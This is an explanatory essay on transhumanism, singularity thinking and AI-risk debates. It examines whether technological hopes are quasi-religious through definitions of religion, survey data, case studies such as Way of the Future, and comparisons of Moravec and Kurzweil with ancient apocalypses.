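# Religious framings of the technological future, the view of humans as inferior, and their effect on the debate about AI risk

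## Terms, people and history needed to follow the debate

For about a century, a loose succession of scientists, philosophers and engineers has held that technology could free people from ageing, disease and the limits of their own minds. Since the 1960s, many of them have expected the decisive advance to come from artificial intelligence, and some have come to fear that this advance would kill everyone. Critics answer that these hopes and fears work like a religion and often come with a low opinion of human beings. Theologians, anthropologists, AI researchers and the founders of AI companies have joined the dispute.

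Several of these parties shared a platform at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching), which is about AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the event (Aleteia, *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?*, 2026). Olah, a self-declared atheist (Fortune, 2026), told the cardinals that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He ended by asking for outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Olah, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He also said that his team, which studies the internal structure of AI models, keeps finding states that functionally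 mirror joy, fear and grief, and that he does not know what this means.

Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Anna Rowlands, a political theologian at Durham University, told the same audience that the encyclical challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, spoke of the "infinite dignity" of every human being. Pope Leo called for AI to be "disarmed". He counts suffering and failure among the things that people grow through and machines cannot copy. Together, the speakers raised the two questions that run through the whole debate: whether people are looking to technology for salvation, and whether they come to think less of human beings when they do.

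### The main terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Supporters and critics disagree about its central idea. Bostrom (2005), a philosopher and transhumanist, counts prosthetics, memory drugs and anti-ageing medicine among the movement's tools in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. On this account, transhumanism would survive even if the more radical technologies proved impossible. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) attributes to the movement the claim that a mind is essentially a pattern of information, which a computer could carry as well as a brain, so that machine intelligence will one day make bodily humans obsolete. That describes some famous transhumanists well but doesn't fit others, such as those who expect people to remain entirely biological and to rewrite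 their genes, whom the academic website Critical Posthumanism mentions in its entry on the subject. The broader definition includes both groups.

A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. It could be a person after a long course of enhancement, a machine that never had a human body, or an "upload", a human mind moved to a computer. Bostrom describes uploading as scanning a particular brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this.

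Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms humans in practically every intellectual task. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the future beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good connected the two ideas in 1965, when he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and its successor could design a better one still. Bostrom quotes Good's conclusion that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The reasoning is valid as far as it goes, but it does not establish how fast the machines would improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even without human involvement. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about this, with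 some thinking a singularity likely and others expecting no very sudden change.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, including when it is more capable than they are.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of this definition involves more philosophy than it seems to. Farman points out that Bostrom, in an influential 2002 analysis, counted as an existential risk a future in which people live on but "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted". Farman takes this as evidence that transhumanists value posthuman life above human life. It is fair evidence about Bostrom's definition but much weaker evidence about everyone who uses the term, since a researcher can fear that AI will kill everybody without having any view on what humans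 ought to become.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority today. The philosopher William MacAskill, who did the most to popularise it, argues from three premises: future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go. The entry at Critical Posthumanism gives a much darker account, in which longtermists look forward to trillions of digital minds spread through space and treat present wars and injustices as "mere ripples" by comparison. Some longtermists count digital minds in their estimates of what is at stake, but the three premises don't depend on them.

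### Critical posthumanism is a different thing

In universities, "posthumanism" mostly refers to critical posthumanism, a school that questions the privileged place of "Man", and not to building superior beings. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, traces the confusion between this school and transhumanism to several causes: both movements took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, both regard the human as something that changes, and transhumanists use the word "posthumanism" in their own sense.

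The literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that the word "posthumanism" can be divided in two places. "Posthuman-ism" means talk about a being that comes after the human, while "post-humanism" means a position that comes after humanism, the tradition that set human beings apart from animals and objects. Critical posthumanists hold the second position, and Herbrechter would call the plan to supersede humans transhumanism. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2019) likewise combines a criticism of the ideal of "Man" as the "allegedly universal measure of all things" with a criticism of the ranking of species. This criticism comes from a historical grievance. Ferrando lists the people whom the supposedly universal picture of the human left at its margins, among them women, enslaved people and disabled people.

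Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985 probably did more than any other text to mix the two up, because its hero is part machine. Haraway used the cyborg to break down the boundaries between human, animal and machine, not to propose a programme of upgrades. In an interview, Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, "Oddkin" & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), she recalled getting grumpy when people call her a post-humanist: "No, I'm not post-human, I'm compost." She meant that a human being is already a community of many species. She was equally impatient with the dreams of going back to nature and of escaping history in a "techno apocalypse", and saw both as a barely secularised Christian story.

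Critical posthumanists therefore object equally to placing humans above animals and to placing machines above humans. Ferrando says explicitly that nothing else, machines included, should inherit the primacy that humans give up. Transhumanism and posthumanism are still discussed together, however. For example, a theological document that the Vatican (2026) published in March covers both in a single section on the gift of life "in the face of transhumanism and posthumanism". The two schools are also not entirely separate. Herbrechter admits that academic posthumanists have often been blind to their own part in supplying technology companies with ideas, and remarks that the leaders of those companies rather like the cyborg.

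### From Fedorov to the AI companies

Later writers traced the history of transhumanism, and most of the early figures they included never called themselves transhumanists. Their histories often start with Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who died in 1903. Fedorov taught that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead by scientific means, and some scholars consider him the first transhumanist. In Britain, the physicist J. D. Bernal speculated in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) about space colonies, bionic implants and brains living on without their bodies.

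The word "transhumanism" is older than the 1957 essay in which, according to most histories, the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, named the movement. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) places Huxley's first attested use in a 1951 lecture, and mentions the suggestion that he had picked the word up from the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who wrote in 1940. In the 1957 essay, *Transhumanism* (reprinted 2015), Huxley proposed better towns, better education and "techniques of spiritual development", but no machines. He defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A few lines later he looked forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking Man, an early human of several hundred thousand years ago. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and it has remained unclear ever since whether transhumanists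 want to improve humanity or leave it behind.

Good's 1965 argument shifted the focus from the human body to the computer. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes transferring a human mind into a machine and presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and heirs. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which uses exponential trends in computing to date the event to about 2045. Kurzweil also expected intelligence to spread outward from Earth afterwards and wake up the "dumb" matter of the universe. Huxley's essay had opened with a similar idea, a universe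 becoming conscious of itself, before Good shifted the focus to computers.

Two of the best-known people to warn about AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, came out of transhumanism, the movement that had most looked forward to it. In the 1990s both took part in an email list run by the Extropians, a Californian group with strong libertarian leanings. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to shed the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier gatherings. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner. Within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he started working on the problem now called alignment. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the same worry to a wide audience.

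The AI companies came out of a neighbouring circle. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, including Olah, and started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. These personal and financial ties are easier to trace than any influence of the ideas on the companies' work. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the ideas did steer the work, and they group them under the name "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies.

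In December 2026, the strongest public AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, proved in November 2026. More than a billion people use AI, and models write most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the methods for keeping such systems aligned remain imperfect.

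### Who wants what

Many labels in this debate began as insults or have become insults, so it is easier to sort people by what they want to happen.

AI safety researchers want advanced AI to remain under human control and to do what people intend. They disagree sharply about how to achieve this. Olah works on the problem at a company that builds such systems, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

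Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, with fewer restrictions. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start the online movement called effective accelerationism in 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" a year later. Andreessen argues that if regulation holds back AI that could have cured someone, that person's death is a form of murder. Most accelerationists want speed because of the benefits to living people. This separates them from successionists, who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place, and who don't necessarily want AI to advance faster. Successionists include Moravec and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning.

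Critics of present harms want attention and regulation to focus on the problems AI systems already cause: biased decisions, surveillance, badly paid data work and the growing power of a few firms. Two prominent critics, the computer scientist Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, tend to regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. The discussion in the Synod Hall covered many of the same harms. Léocadie Lushombo, a Congolese theologian on the panel, spoke about the mines in the Global South that supply minerals for AI hardware, and warned that AI "can very easily be colonial".

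Religious critics believe that people's worth does not depend on how well they perform, and they want technology to serve people. Cardinal Michael Czerny said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". These critics do not oppose technology as such. Leo acknowledged the benefits of AI, and Church leaders have been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade at the Minerva Dialogues. Some believers embrace technology much more fully. Farman describes the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's work among Mormon transhumanists, who see the technological resurrection of the dead and the idea that humans can become gods as close to what their church already teaches.

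## What it means to call a belief about technology quasi-religious

Transhumanists have never agreed on whether their view is a religion. Julian Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years before his essay on transhumanism, and he openly used words like "destiny" and "the sacred". Bostrom sees the movement as an extension of secular humanism. In 2006 another transhumanist, Gregory Jordan, urged his colleagues to define and develop it as a religion. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, the historian of Jewish thought Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) discusses all three and concedes that the answer depends on how "religion" is defined.

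Many critics make the weaker claim that hopes and fears about technology are quasi-religious. They mean that these hopes and fears have some of the functions, experiences or story patterns of religion, although the people who hold them don't call them a religion. Many beliefs could meet that standard, so nobody can assess the claim without knowing which features the critic is looking for and how many would be enough.

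### Four kinds of definition

Substantive definitions identify religion by what people believe in, typically gods, spirits or other superhuman beings. The evidence would be creeds, prayers and sincere statements about what exists. If "superhuman" simply means exceeding human abilities, expecting a superintelligence would count as religious, because a superintelligence is superhuman by definition. If it means "supernatural", merely expecting a very capable computer would not count. Jordan tried to avoid this result by calling future godlike beings "supernatural" in the sense that they would have the greatest powers possible in nature, but the word normally excludes powers that are possible in nature.

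In *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion* (2025), the Zurich media scholar Michael Latzer used three looser kinds of definition. Functional definitions identify religion by what it does, so they don't require a god. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim stressed that shared rites bind people into a moral community. For the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, religion helps people live with contingency, the fact that things could have turned out otherwise. To show that a belief is religious in this functional sense, a researcher would have to go beyond reading manifestos and study the belief's effects, such as whether it helps people cope with a death or makes them help each other.

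Phenomenological definitions start from what people do and feel. Latzer looks for myths, rituals and experiences of transcendence (moments that seem to go beyond ordinary reality). Interviews, diaries and observation of daily habits would count as evidence.

The fourth kind covers religion outside religious institutions. Edward Bailey's "implicit religion" is conduct that looks religious to an observer, whether or not the people involved see it that way. Thomas Luckmann's "invisible religion" is a private faith that is hard to spot because it has no church. The evidence for this kind is people's ordinary routines, and their denials carry little weight. This is a serious weakness, because an observer who has decided that a habit is religious can hardly be proved wrong.

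Scholars also combine these approaches in checklists. Tirosh-Samuelson cites one that includes supernatural beings, a division between sacred and profane, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, and a worldview tied to a way of life and a social group. World religions share "at least some" of these features, but the list sets no minimum number for counting as a religion.

### Latzer's "techno-religion"

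Latzer argues that digitalization, which earlier writers expected to make the world more rational, has produced a new form of religion. By digitalization he means three connected processes, which he calls the Digital Trinity: companies turn areas of life into data, algorithms use the data to make decisions, and markets move onto platforms. The comparison with Father, Son and Holy Spirit is only partly serious, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

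Whether a belief about technology is quasi-religious depends first on what it does for people. According to Latzer, digital services increasingly do what churches used to do: reduce complexity, help people handle uncertainty, contribute to a sense of meaning, answer fundamental questions, provide security and hold groups together. People consult algorithms much as their ancestors consulted oracles. Since they can't inspect how the algorithms work, trusting them involves a lot of faith.

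The other half of Latzer's argument concerns beliefs and practices. He counts Kurzweil, Bostrom and Elon Musk among the prophets, whose promises politicians spread through national digital strategies. The central doctrine is that people can direct human evolution by technical means and so acquire the attributes of God: omnipresence by colonising space, omnipotence by creating virtual life, omniscience through generative AI and eternal life through uploading. Ordinary users rank below the prophets, and have theories about how the algorithm works and fixed routines of scrolling. They treat technology as sacred because it extends the self, which modern culture had already made sacred.

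Latzer concedes a good deal. Many uses of digital technology are entirely secular. The techno-religion has no official church, no clergy and no deities. Among users, transhumanist ideology is a minority opinion. Research on whole populations is scarce, and his main evidence of this kind is a representative survey of Swiss internet users that he and his colleagues conducted in 2025:

- 45% believed that there will be an artificial general intelligence superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life, and 59% of these expected it within five years.
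- 21% believed that technology can enhance human abilities, and 19% that it can surpass biological evolution.
- 23% believed that a higher power controls the recommendations they get on social media or health apps.
- 28% described their internet use as ritualised, and between 8% and 16% reported experiences that went beyond everyday reality.
- 34% of those aged 14 to 19 found peace of mind through regular use when they had problems.

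The largest number is the weakest evidence of quasi-religious belief, because expecting a machine that outperforms people is a forecast, and someone who dreads the machine would give the same answer as someone who longs for it. A "ritualised" habit forms a fixed part of the day, but so do many non-religious habits, such as brushing one's teeth. The belief in a higher power is much more surprising, though some respondents may have been thinking of a company.

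The argument also has a gap, because a fairly small number of transhumanists hold the doctrine while almost everyone with a phone has the habits. Latzer's figures don't show whether teenagers who find peace of mind online also believe in directed evolution. If these are different people, there is an ideology and a set of habits, but not yet a religion that includes both. Latzer answers that transhumanist entrepreneurs and engineers largely decide what the services look like. That may be true, but it would give transhumanists power over users without showing that users share their faith.

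### A secularist faith, and three critics

Tirosh-Samuelson makes a narrower claim, about transhumanism alone. She argues that transhumanists secularize religious themes and also treat technology as a means of salvation. She calls the strand focused on enhancing human beings now "straightforwardly secular" and the strand focused on future immortality in computers "saturated with religious themes".

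Tirosh-Samuelson argues that transhumanism and the traditional religions share the pursuit of perfection, the wish to end poverty, sickness and suffering, and a preoccupation with transcendence. Like Jews and Christians, many transhumanists expect the present world to end in a better one, although they expect people to bring this about without God. The main difference is that transhumanists rely on technology instead of prayer, ritual and moral discipline. She adds that the movement has leaders, authoritative texts and a wish to recruit, and concludes that "by all measures" it functions as a religion, though a secularised one.

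Transhumanism does not yet meet one of her own criteria for a religion, since she writes that it will develop rituals eventually. Several of the features she says it shares with religion would also fit a public health department. Her conclusion covers the whole movement, although she has just described half of it as secular. Her case is much stronger for those who believe in immortality through computers, especially Kurzweil, who has speculated about using technology to bring back his dead father.

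In later work she went further and called transhumanism "techno-idolatry", the worship of human products in place of God. Michael Sherbert replied to this charge in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry* (*Religions*, 2025), though he praised her earlier account of a secularist faith. He borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's distinction between an idol, which replaces the god, and a fetish, a made object that people invest with power and that keeps pointing to something absent. His examples of fetishes come from Judaism and include the shofar, a ram's horn that calls the congregation to repentance, and tefillin, small boxes of Torah passages that worshippers bind to their bodies. Jews revere these objects without taking them for God, a mistake the story of the Golden Calf warns against. Sherbert thinks AI and brain implants can play a similar part for transhumanists. He accepts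 that a fetish can become an idol, and gives as an example Kurzweil's confident prediction that the singularity will arrive in 2045.

Sherbert also objects, plainly rightly, that the movement as a whole can't consist in rejecting a transcendent God, because Christian and Mormon transhumanists believe in one. The argument about fetishes helps transhumanists less than it seems to, because it defends them against the charge of idolatry by making them more like religious believers. It is also too broad. Sherbert follows Derrida in holding that fetishism begins as soon as people produce things, so the concept can't distinguish a transhumanist from anyone who treasures a wedding ring.

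Tirosh-Samuelson and Sherbert both work from texts, but Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, want scholars to start from what transhumanists experience. They use the work of the American philosopher William James, who in 1902 defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. James gave mystical experiences four marks: they defy description, seem to reveal a truth, soon pass, and come over a person who does not control them. He also judged such experiences by their effects on a person's life rather than their origin, so by his standard an experience in virtual reality or under a drug could be as genuine as any other.

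The evidence is thin so far. Horváth and Lovász did no interviews of their own and took their main testimony from Jon Bialecki's fieldwork among Mormon transhumanists. One member of the group remembers a difficult birth in hospital: "The machines brought me life. I had grown fond of them." Horváth and Lovász suggest that such experiences have all the hallmarks James described. The patient was passive and the event was short, but the quoted words give no sign that the experience defied description or revealed a hidden truth. Many people with no interest in transhumanism must also have felt grateful to hospital equipment. The speakers were already religious, so their reports are weak evidence about the atheists who, according to Tirosh-Samuelson, make up much of the movement. Horváth and Lovász call for fieldwork and conclude only that transhumanism can function as a religion where it leads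 to experiences of this kind.

Horváth and Lovász are more persuasive as critics. They point out that two of Tirosh-Samuelson's descriptions of transhumanism conflict. She classes it as a new religious movement, the scholarly term for young minority religions, which she says typically offer esoteric knowledge and depend on a charismatic leader. But she also approves of the phrase "technoreligion for the masses". Horváth and Lovász agree with Boris Rähme that moderate transhumanists, who support existing enhancements and gradual progress, differ from "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies. Rähme applies a substantive definition of religion and prefers to call transhumanism an ideology, because most of its supporters believe in nothing supernatural.

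### Five hard cases

The definitions give quite different results for the same people.

| Case | Substantive | Functional | Phenomenological | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | Yes, with a god still to come | Unproven | Unproven | Openly religious |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Openly religious |
| "Blessed by the algorithm" | Rarely, and perhaps in jest | For some | In part | Yes |
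| Engineer who expects superintelligence | No | Depends on the engineer | No | Possibly |
| Football fandom | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015. It was a tax-exempt, non-profit religious corporation whose mission was to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". By early 2021 Levandowski had closed it and given its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017. He reopened the church in 2023 and spoke of "a couple thousand people" who wanted a spiritual connection with AI. Formally, this is the clearest case of a quasi-religious belief about technology, because it has a church, a leader and a god. A Durkheimian would also look for a congregation, and the unchanged funds suggest it may not have had one. Some commentators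 suspected that the church was a joke or a tax arrangement.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association. Its members hold an actual religious faith, which existed before the technology. In *The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2012) distinguishes a thin commitment to transforming human beings from Transhumanism, a specific ideology of the Enlightenment. Believers can adopt the thin version and keep their doctrines, so the existence of Mormon transhumanists does not make it religious, any more than Mormon doctors make medicine religious.

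Both groups openly say they are religious, so they are not quasi-religious. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, likewise distinguishes people who set out to build belief systems around a coming superintelligence from people who only talk about AI as godlike, whose religiosity is implicit. Critics who cite Way of the Future as proof of what goes on in ordinary AI laboratories overlook this difference.

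Her own research is mostly about the implicit kind. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, written between September 2014 and October 2019. People felt blessed when their videos spread or when Spotify chose good music for them. The tweet with the most responses came from a Twitter executive who had overheard a Lyft driver say it about a good day's work. Singler sorted the tweets by hand. Most were about luck with content, recommendations or jobs, or gave no context. Only 26, about one in seven, contained specifically religious elements such as altars, prayers or "algorithm gods".

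Singler connects the phrase with opacity and insecurity, because drivers depend on the algorithm for their income and can't see how it assigns the work. This is close to what a functional definition would predict. She acknowledges that many of the posts were parodies, but argues that parody can help a new religion develop by giving it something to refer back to. This is possible, but we can't tell from the posts how many of their writers believed anything. She does not claim that the phrase represents a growing trend.

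An engineer might think that superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years, but attend no meetings and perform no rites. In 2002 the futurist Mitchell Howe wrote something like a defence of this engineer. He argued that the "Sysop", an idea from Yudkowsky's writings of a superintelligence that would act as a kind of systems operator for the world, was not a god because it would expect no worship, could not have created the universe, would take orders from mortals, and might never exist. On a substantive definition, that is enough to show that the engineer's belief is not religious. A Durkheimian would agree that it is not, because the engineer has no community of believers. A follower of Luhmann would also need to know what the belief does for the engineer. It serves a religious function if it has stopped the engineer worrying about death, but not if it is simply one opinion among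 others, like a view on next year's interest rates.

Football is a useful control because most people would hesitate to call it a religion. Supporters gather every week, sing together, wear the team's colours, travel far to particular grounds and pass their loyalty on to their children. A stadium after a late goal is a clear example of what Durkheim called collective effervescence, the shared excitement of an assembled crowd. Football fans therefore fit the functional and phenomenological definitions far better than the engineer does and, on the available evidence, better than Way of the Future.

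### If football counts, what doesn't?

The main objection to functional definitions of religion is that they include too much. If religion is whatever gives people meaning, belonging and a way to cope with uncertainty, then political parties, marathon running and demanding jobs are religions for some of the people involved. Latzer himself cites Carolyn Chen's study of Silicon Valley, which found that tech companies give their workers the purpose and community that other people used to find in congregations. If the word applies equally to phones, employers and football clubs, applying it to AI conveys little about AI.

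Latzer thinks that religion does not disappear from modern societies but takes new forms, and that religiousness is a stance towards the world that requires neither a church nor a personal God. This position is consistent, but it comes close to saying that everybody has some religion, which weakens his appeal to readers to free themselves from techno-religion. If everybody has a religion, readers need a special reason to give up this one. The reasons he offers, such as blind trust in opaque systems and the loss of independent judgement, would be just as good if he did not call the belief a religion.

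A student put the objection to Singler with an everyday example. If someone on a night out says "those jeans are really blessing you", nobody thinks that jeans are a god. Marta Kołodziejska, a scholar of digital religion, raised the similar case of shoppers who feel "blessed by the thrift gods". In *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods*, Singler (2023) replies that people know what jeans are and what they do, but nobody firmly understands the attributes of AI. She argues that AI attracts religious language because, like ghosts and zombies, it falls between familiar categories. She finds the thrift gods a weaker counterexample because people have long used gods to explain luck.

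This explains well why people use religious words about AI, but it doesn't show that they mean them. It also implies that the habit should fade as AI becomes familiar, which Kołodziejska thinks happened with the internet. Singler doubts that it will fade, because people treat AI as someone they can talk to, whereas they still treat the internet as a kind of space. AI is now familiar enough for researchers to find out who was right.

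Singler also declines to define religion. She proposes that scholars assume people who use religious metaphors are acting on some idea of religion of their own. This approach includes Levandowski but excludes most football fans. It is sensible for studying people who talk in religious terms, but a critic can't use it to show that an engineer is religious without knowing it. Singler admits that saying scholars of religion study religion is partly a tautology.

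A better fix is to require some religious content as well as the functions. Football gives people belonging and ecstasy, but it has no account of how history will end and does not promise to abolish death. Some transhumanists offer both. This requirement would exclude the football club, the job, the engineer who only makes a forecast, and most of Latzer's ordinary users, but would still include someone who lives expecting to be uploaded. The case for a technological religion then depends largely on whether these beliefs about technology really resemble religious ones in content. Robert Geraci and David Noble have tried to show that they do, using the writings of engineers and futurists.

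### What the label can establish

Used carefully, the label can draw attention to who has authority in a group, what newcomers have to learn, and what comfort members get, all of which a purely technical discussion would miss. It can also lead to explanations that researchers can test. For example, if drivers talk of blessings because they cannot see how work is assigned and their income is insecure, such talk should become rarer on platforms that explain how they assign work.

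Even if a movement's most famous members hold quasi-religious beliefs, the movement as a whole may not be religious. Calling a prediction quasi-religious also doesn't settle whether it is true, since people can hold correct or mistaken beliefs with or without religious fervour. Claims about what people feel need their own evidence. "Transhumanism is a religion" is too vague to test, but someone could ask readers of Kurzweil whether they are less afraid of dying because they expect to be alive in 2045.

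## Technology as salvation

Technological salvation is the belief that technology will do what religions promise and free people from death, suffering and want. Around 2000, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world", and he thought the singularity could bring every human being "life without bound, without end". The scholar of religion Oliver Krüger quotes both lines in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021) and adds that Yudkowsky was an atheist who wanted a sharp distinction between the singularity and religious ideas.

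Ordinary optimists about technology expect particular improvements, such as a better malaria vaccine or cheaper solar power. They can be wrong about one and right about another, and they still expect people to die. Someone who hopes for technological salvation expects the whole human condition to change permanently. Some cases fall in between. A person who hopes to live to 150 is probably just an optimist, but one who hopes to do so because someone will have abolished ageing by then is harder to classify.

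Solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which criticised, among other things, apps and sensors meant to solve problems like obesity. A founder who thinks an app can end loneliness is a solutionist, but may have no opinion about immortality. Someone can also hope for salvation through technology without being a solutionist. Yudkowsky, for example, still thinks a wonderful future is possible if people get AI right, but he now looks to governments rather than engineers to prevent the worst outcomes.

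The second half of the definition, about doing what religions promise, is less precise than it seems. Christian salvation includes forgiveness and life with God, and neither has an obvious technical equivalent. In *Homo Novus*, the theologian Oliver Dürr (2021) criticises transhumanism using what he calls "perfected finitude", the idea of completing a finite life rather than removing its limits. Many Buddhists regard endless rebirth as what people need to be saved from. Technology could therefore end death, suffering and poverty without giving many believers what they mean by salvation.

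### Noble and Midgley on the history

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), argued that Western inventors have been pursuing something like salvation for a thousand years. He traces this hope from the ninth century, when Christian thinkers first connected practical crafts with redemption, to the twentieth. Christians believed that humanity had lost its likeness to God in the Fall, and according to Noble, technology came to look like a way of getting it back. Publishers Weekly's piece on the book quotes his remark that advocates of AI "wax eloquent about the possibilities of machine-based immortality and resurrection". George Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, suggested that Noble could have called his book a history of the harmony between science and theology, in contrast to Andrew Dickson White's famous 1896 history of their warfare.

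Inventors' use of religious language is easy to document. Noble makes the stronger claim that religious visions drove their interest in technology. A reviewer, in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, suspects that people first wanted better tools for ordinary reasons and then justified them with whatever their culture provided, which in Europe was Christianity. Anyone who left out the religious justification risked being suspected of worldliness or even magic.

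Both accounts predict the same pious prefaces, so finding more of them won't show which account is right, but inventors' private papers might. If Noble is right, inventors should have been as devout in their notebooks as in their dedications, and should sometimes have chosen a project with religious meaning over a more useful one.

J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, call today's enthusiasm for AI the latest chapter of Noble's history, because it combines utopian hopes, a passion for leaving the body behind and a fervour for godlike entities. They also raise the possibility that the apocalyptic talk is "just clickbait and marketing hype". If so, companies are describing their products in terms that win support, as the Metanexus reviewer thinks medieval inventors did.

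In *Science as Salvation* (1992), the philosopher Mary Midgley examined popular books by scientists, especially the passages where they go beyond their results and start to prophesy. Her examples include J. D. Bernal's brains without bodies and *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), in which the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler imagine life spreading until it controls all the matter in the universe. Midgley objected that readers mistake these visions for science because scientists wrote them, and so don't examine them as they would a moral or religious claim. She did not want scientists to give up such visions, since she thought everybody needs some picture of what life is for. Her criticism doesn't depend on a historical link with Christianity, so it would hold even if Noble were wrong about the Middle Ages.

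### Moravec and Kurzweil beside the ancient apocalypses

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison between hopes for AI and particular religious texts. An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text that reveals a divine plan. Jewish and Christian authors wrote the ancient ones between the second century BCE and the first century CE, mostly under Greek or Roman rule. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features in both these texts and popular books on robotics and AI: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies.

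*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) added a dualism of mind and body and a history that ends in two stages. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) based the modern side of the comparison mainly on Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* (1999) and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*.

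| Feature | Ancient text | Moravec or Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | 4 Ezra: God made "not one world but two" | Both separate mind from body, and identify a person with a pattern in the brain |
| Alienation | 1 Enoch: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail" | Moravec: the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst part of dying |
| An end that is certain and near | Revelation: "the time is near" | Kurzweil: a "Law of Accelerating Returns" leads to the singularity in 2045 |
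| Two stages | Revelation: Christ reigns for a thousand years, and then the New Jerusalem comes | Moravec: people first enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" among helpful robots, and later upload their minds |
| A new world | Revelation: "a new heaven and a new earth" | Moravec: spreading robots leave "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" |
| New bodies | 1 Corinthians: flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God | Kurzweil: in a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine" |
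| The return of the dead | 2 Baruch: the earth gives back its dead | Moravec: future minds simulate the dead so exactly that they live again |

The most telling of these parallels are resurrection, a paradise in two stages and a remade cosmos. These are strange ideas for two technologists to share with first-century Jewish and Christian writers, and coincidence does not explain this very well. Dissatisfaction with the present and hope for something better are much less telling, because almost every movement for change has them, including public health.

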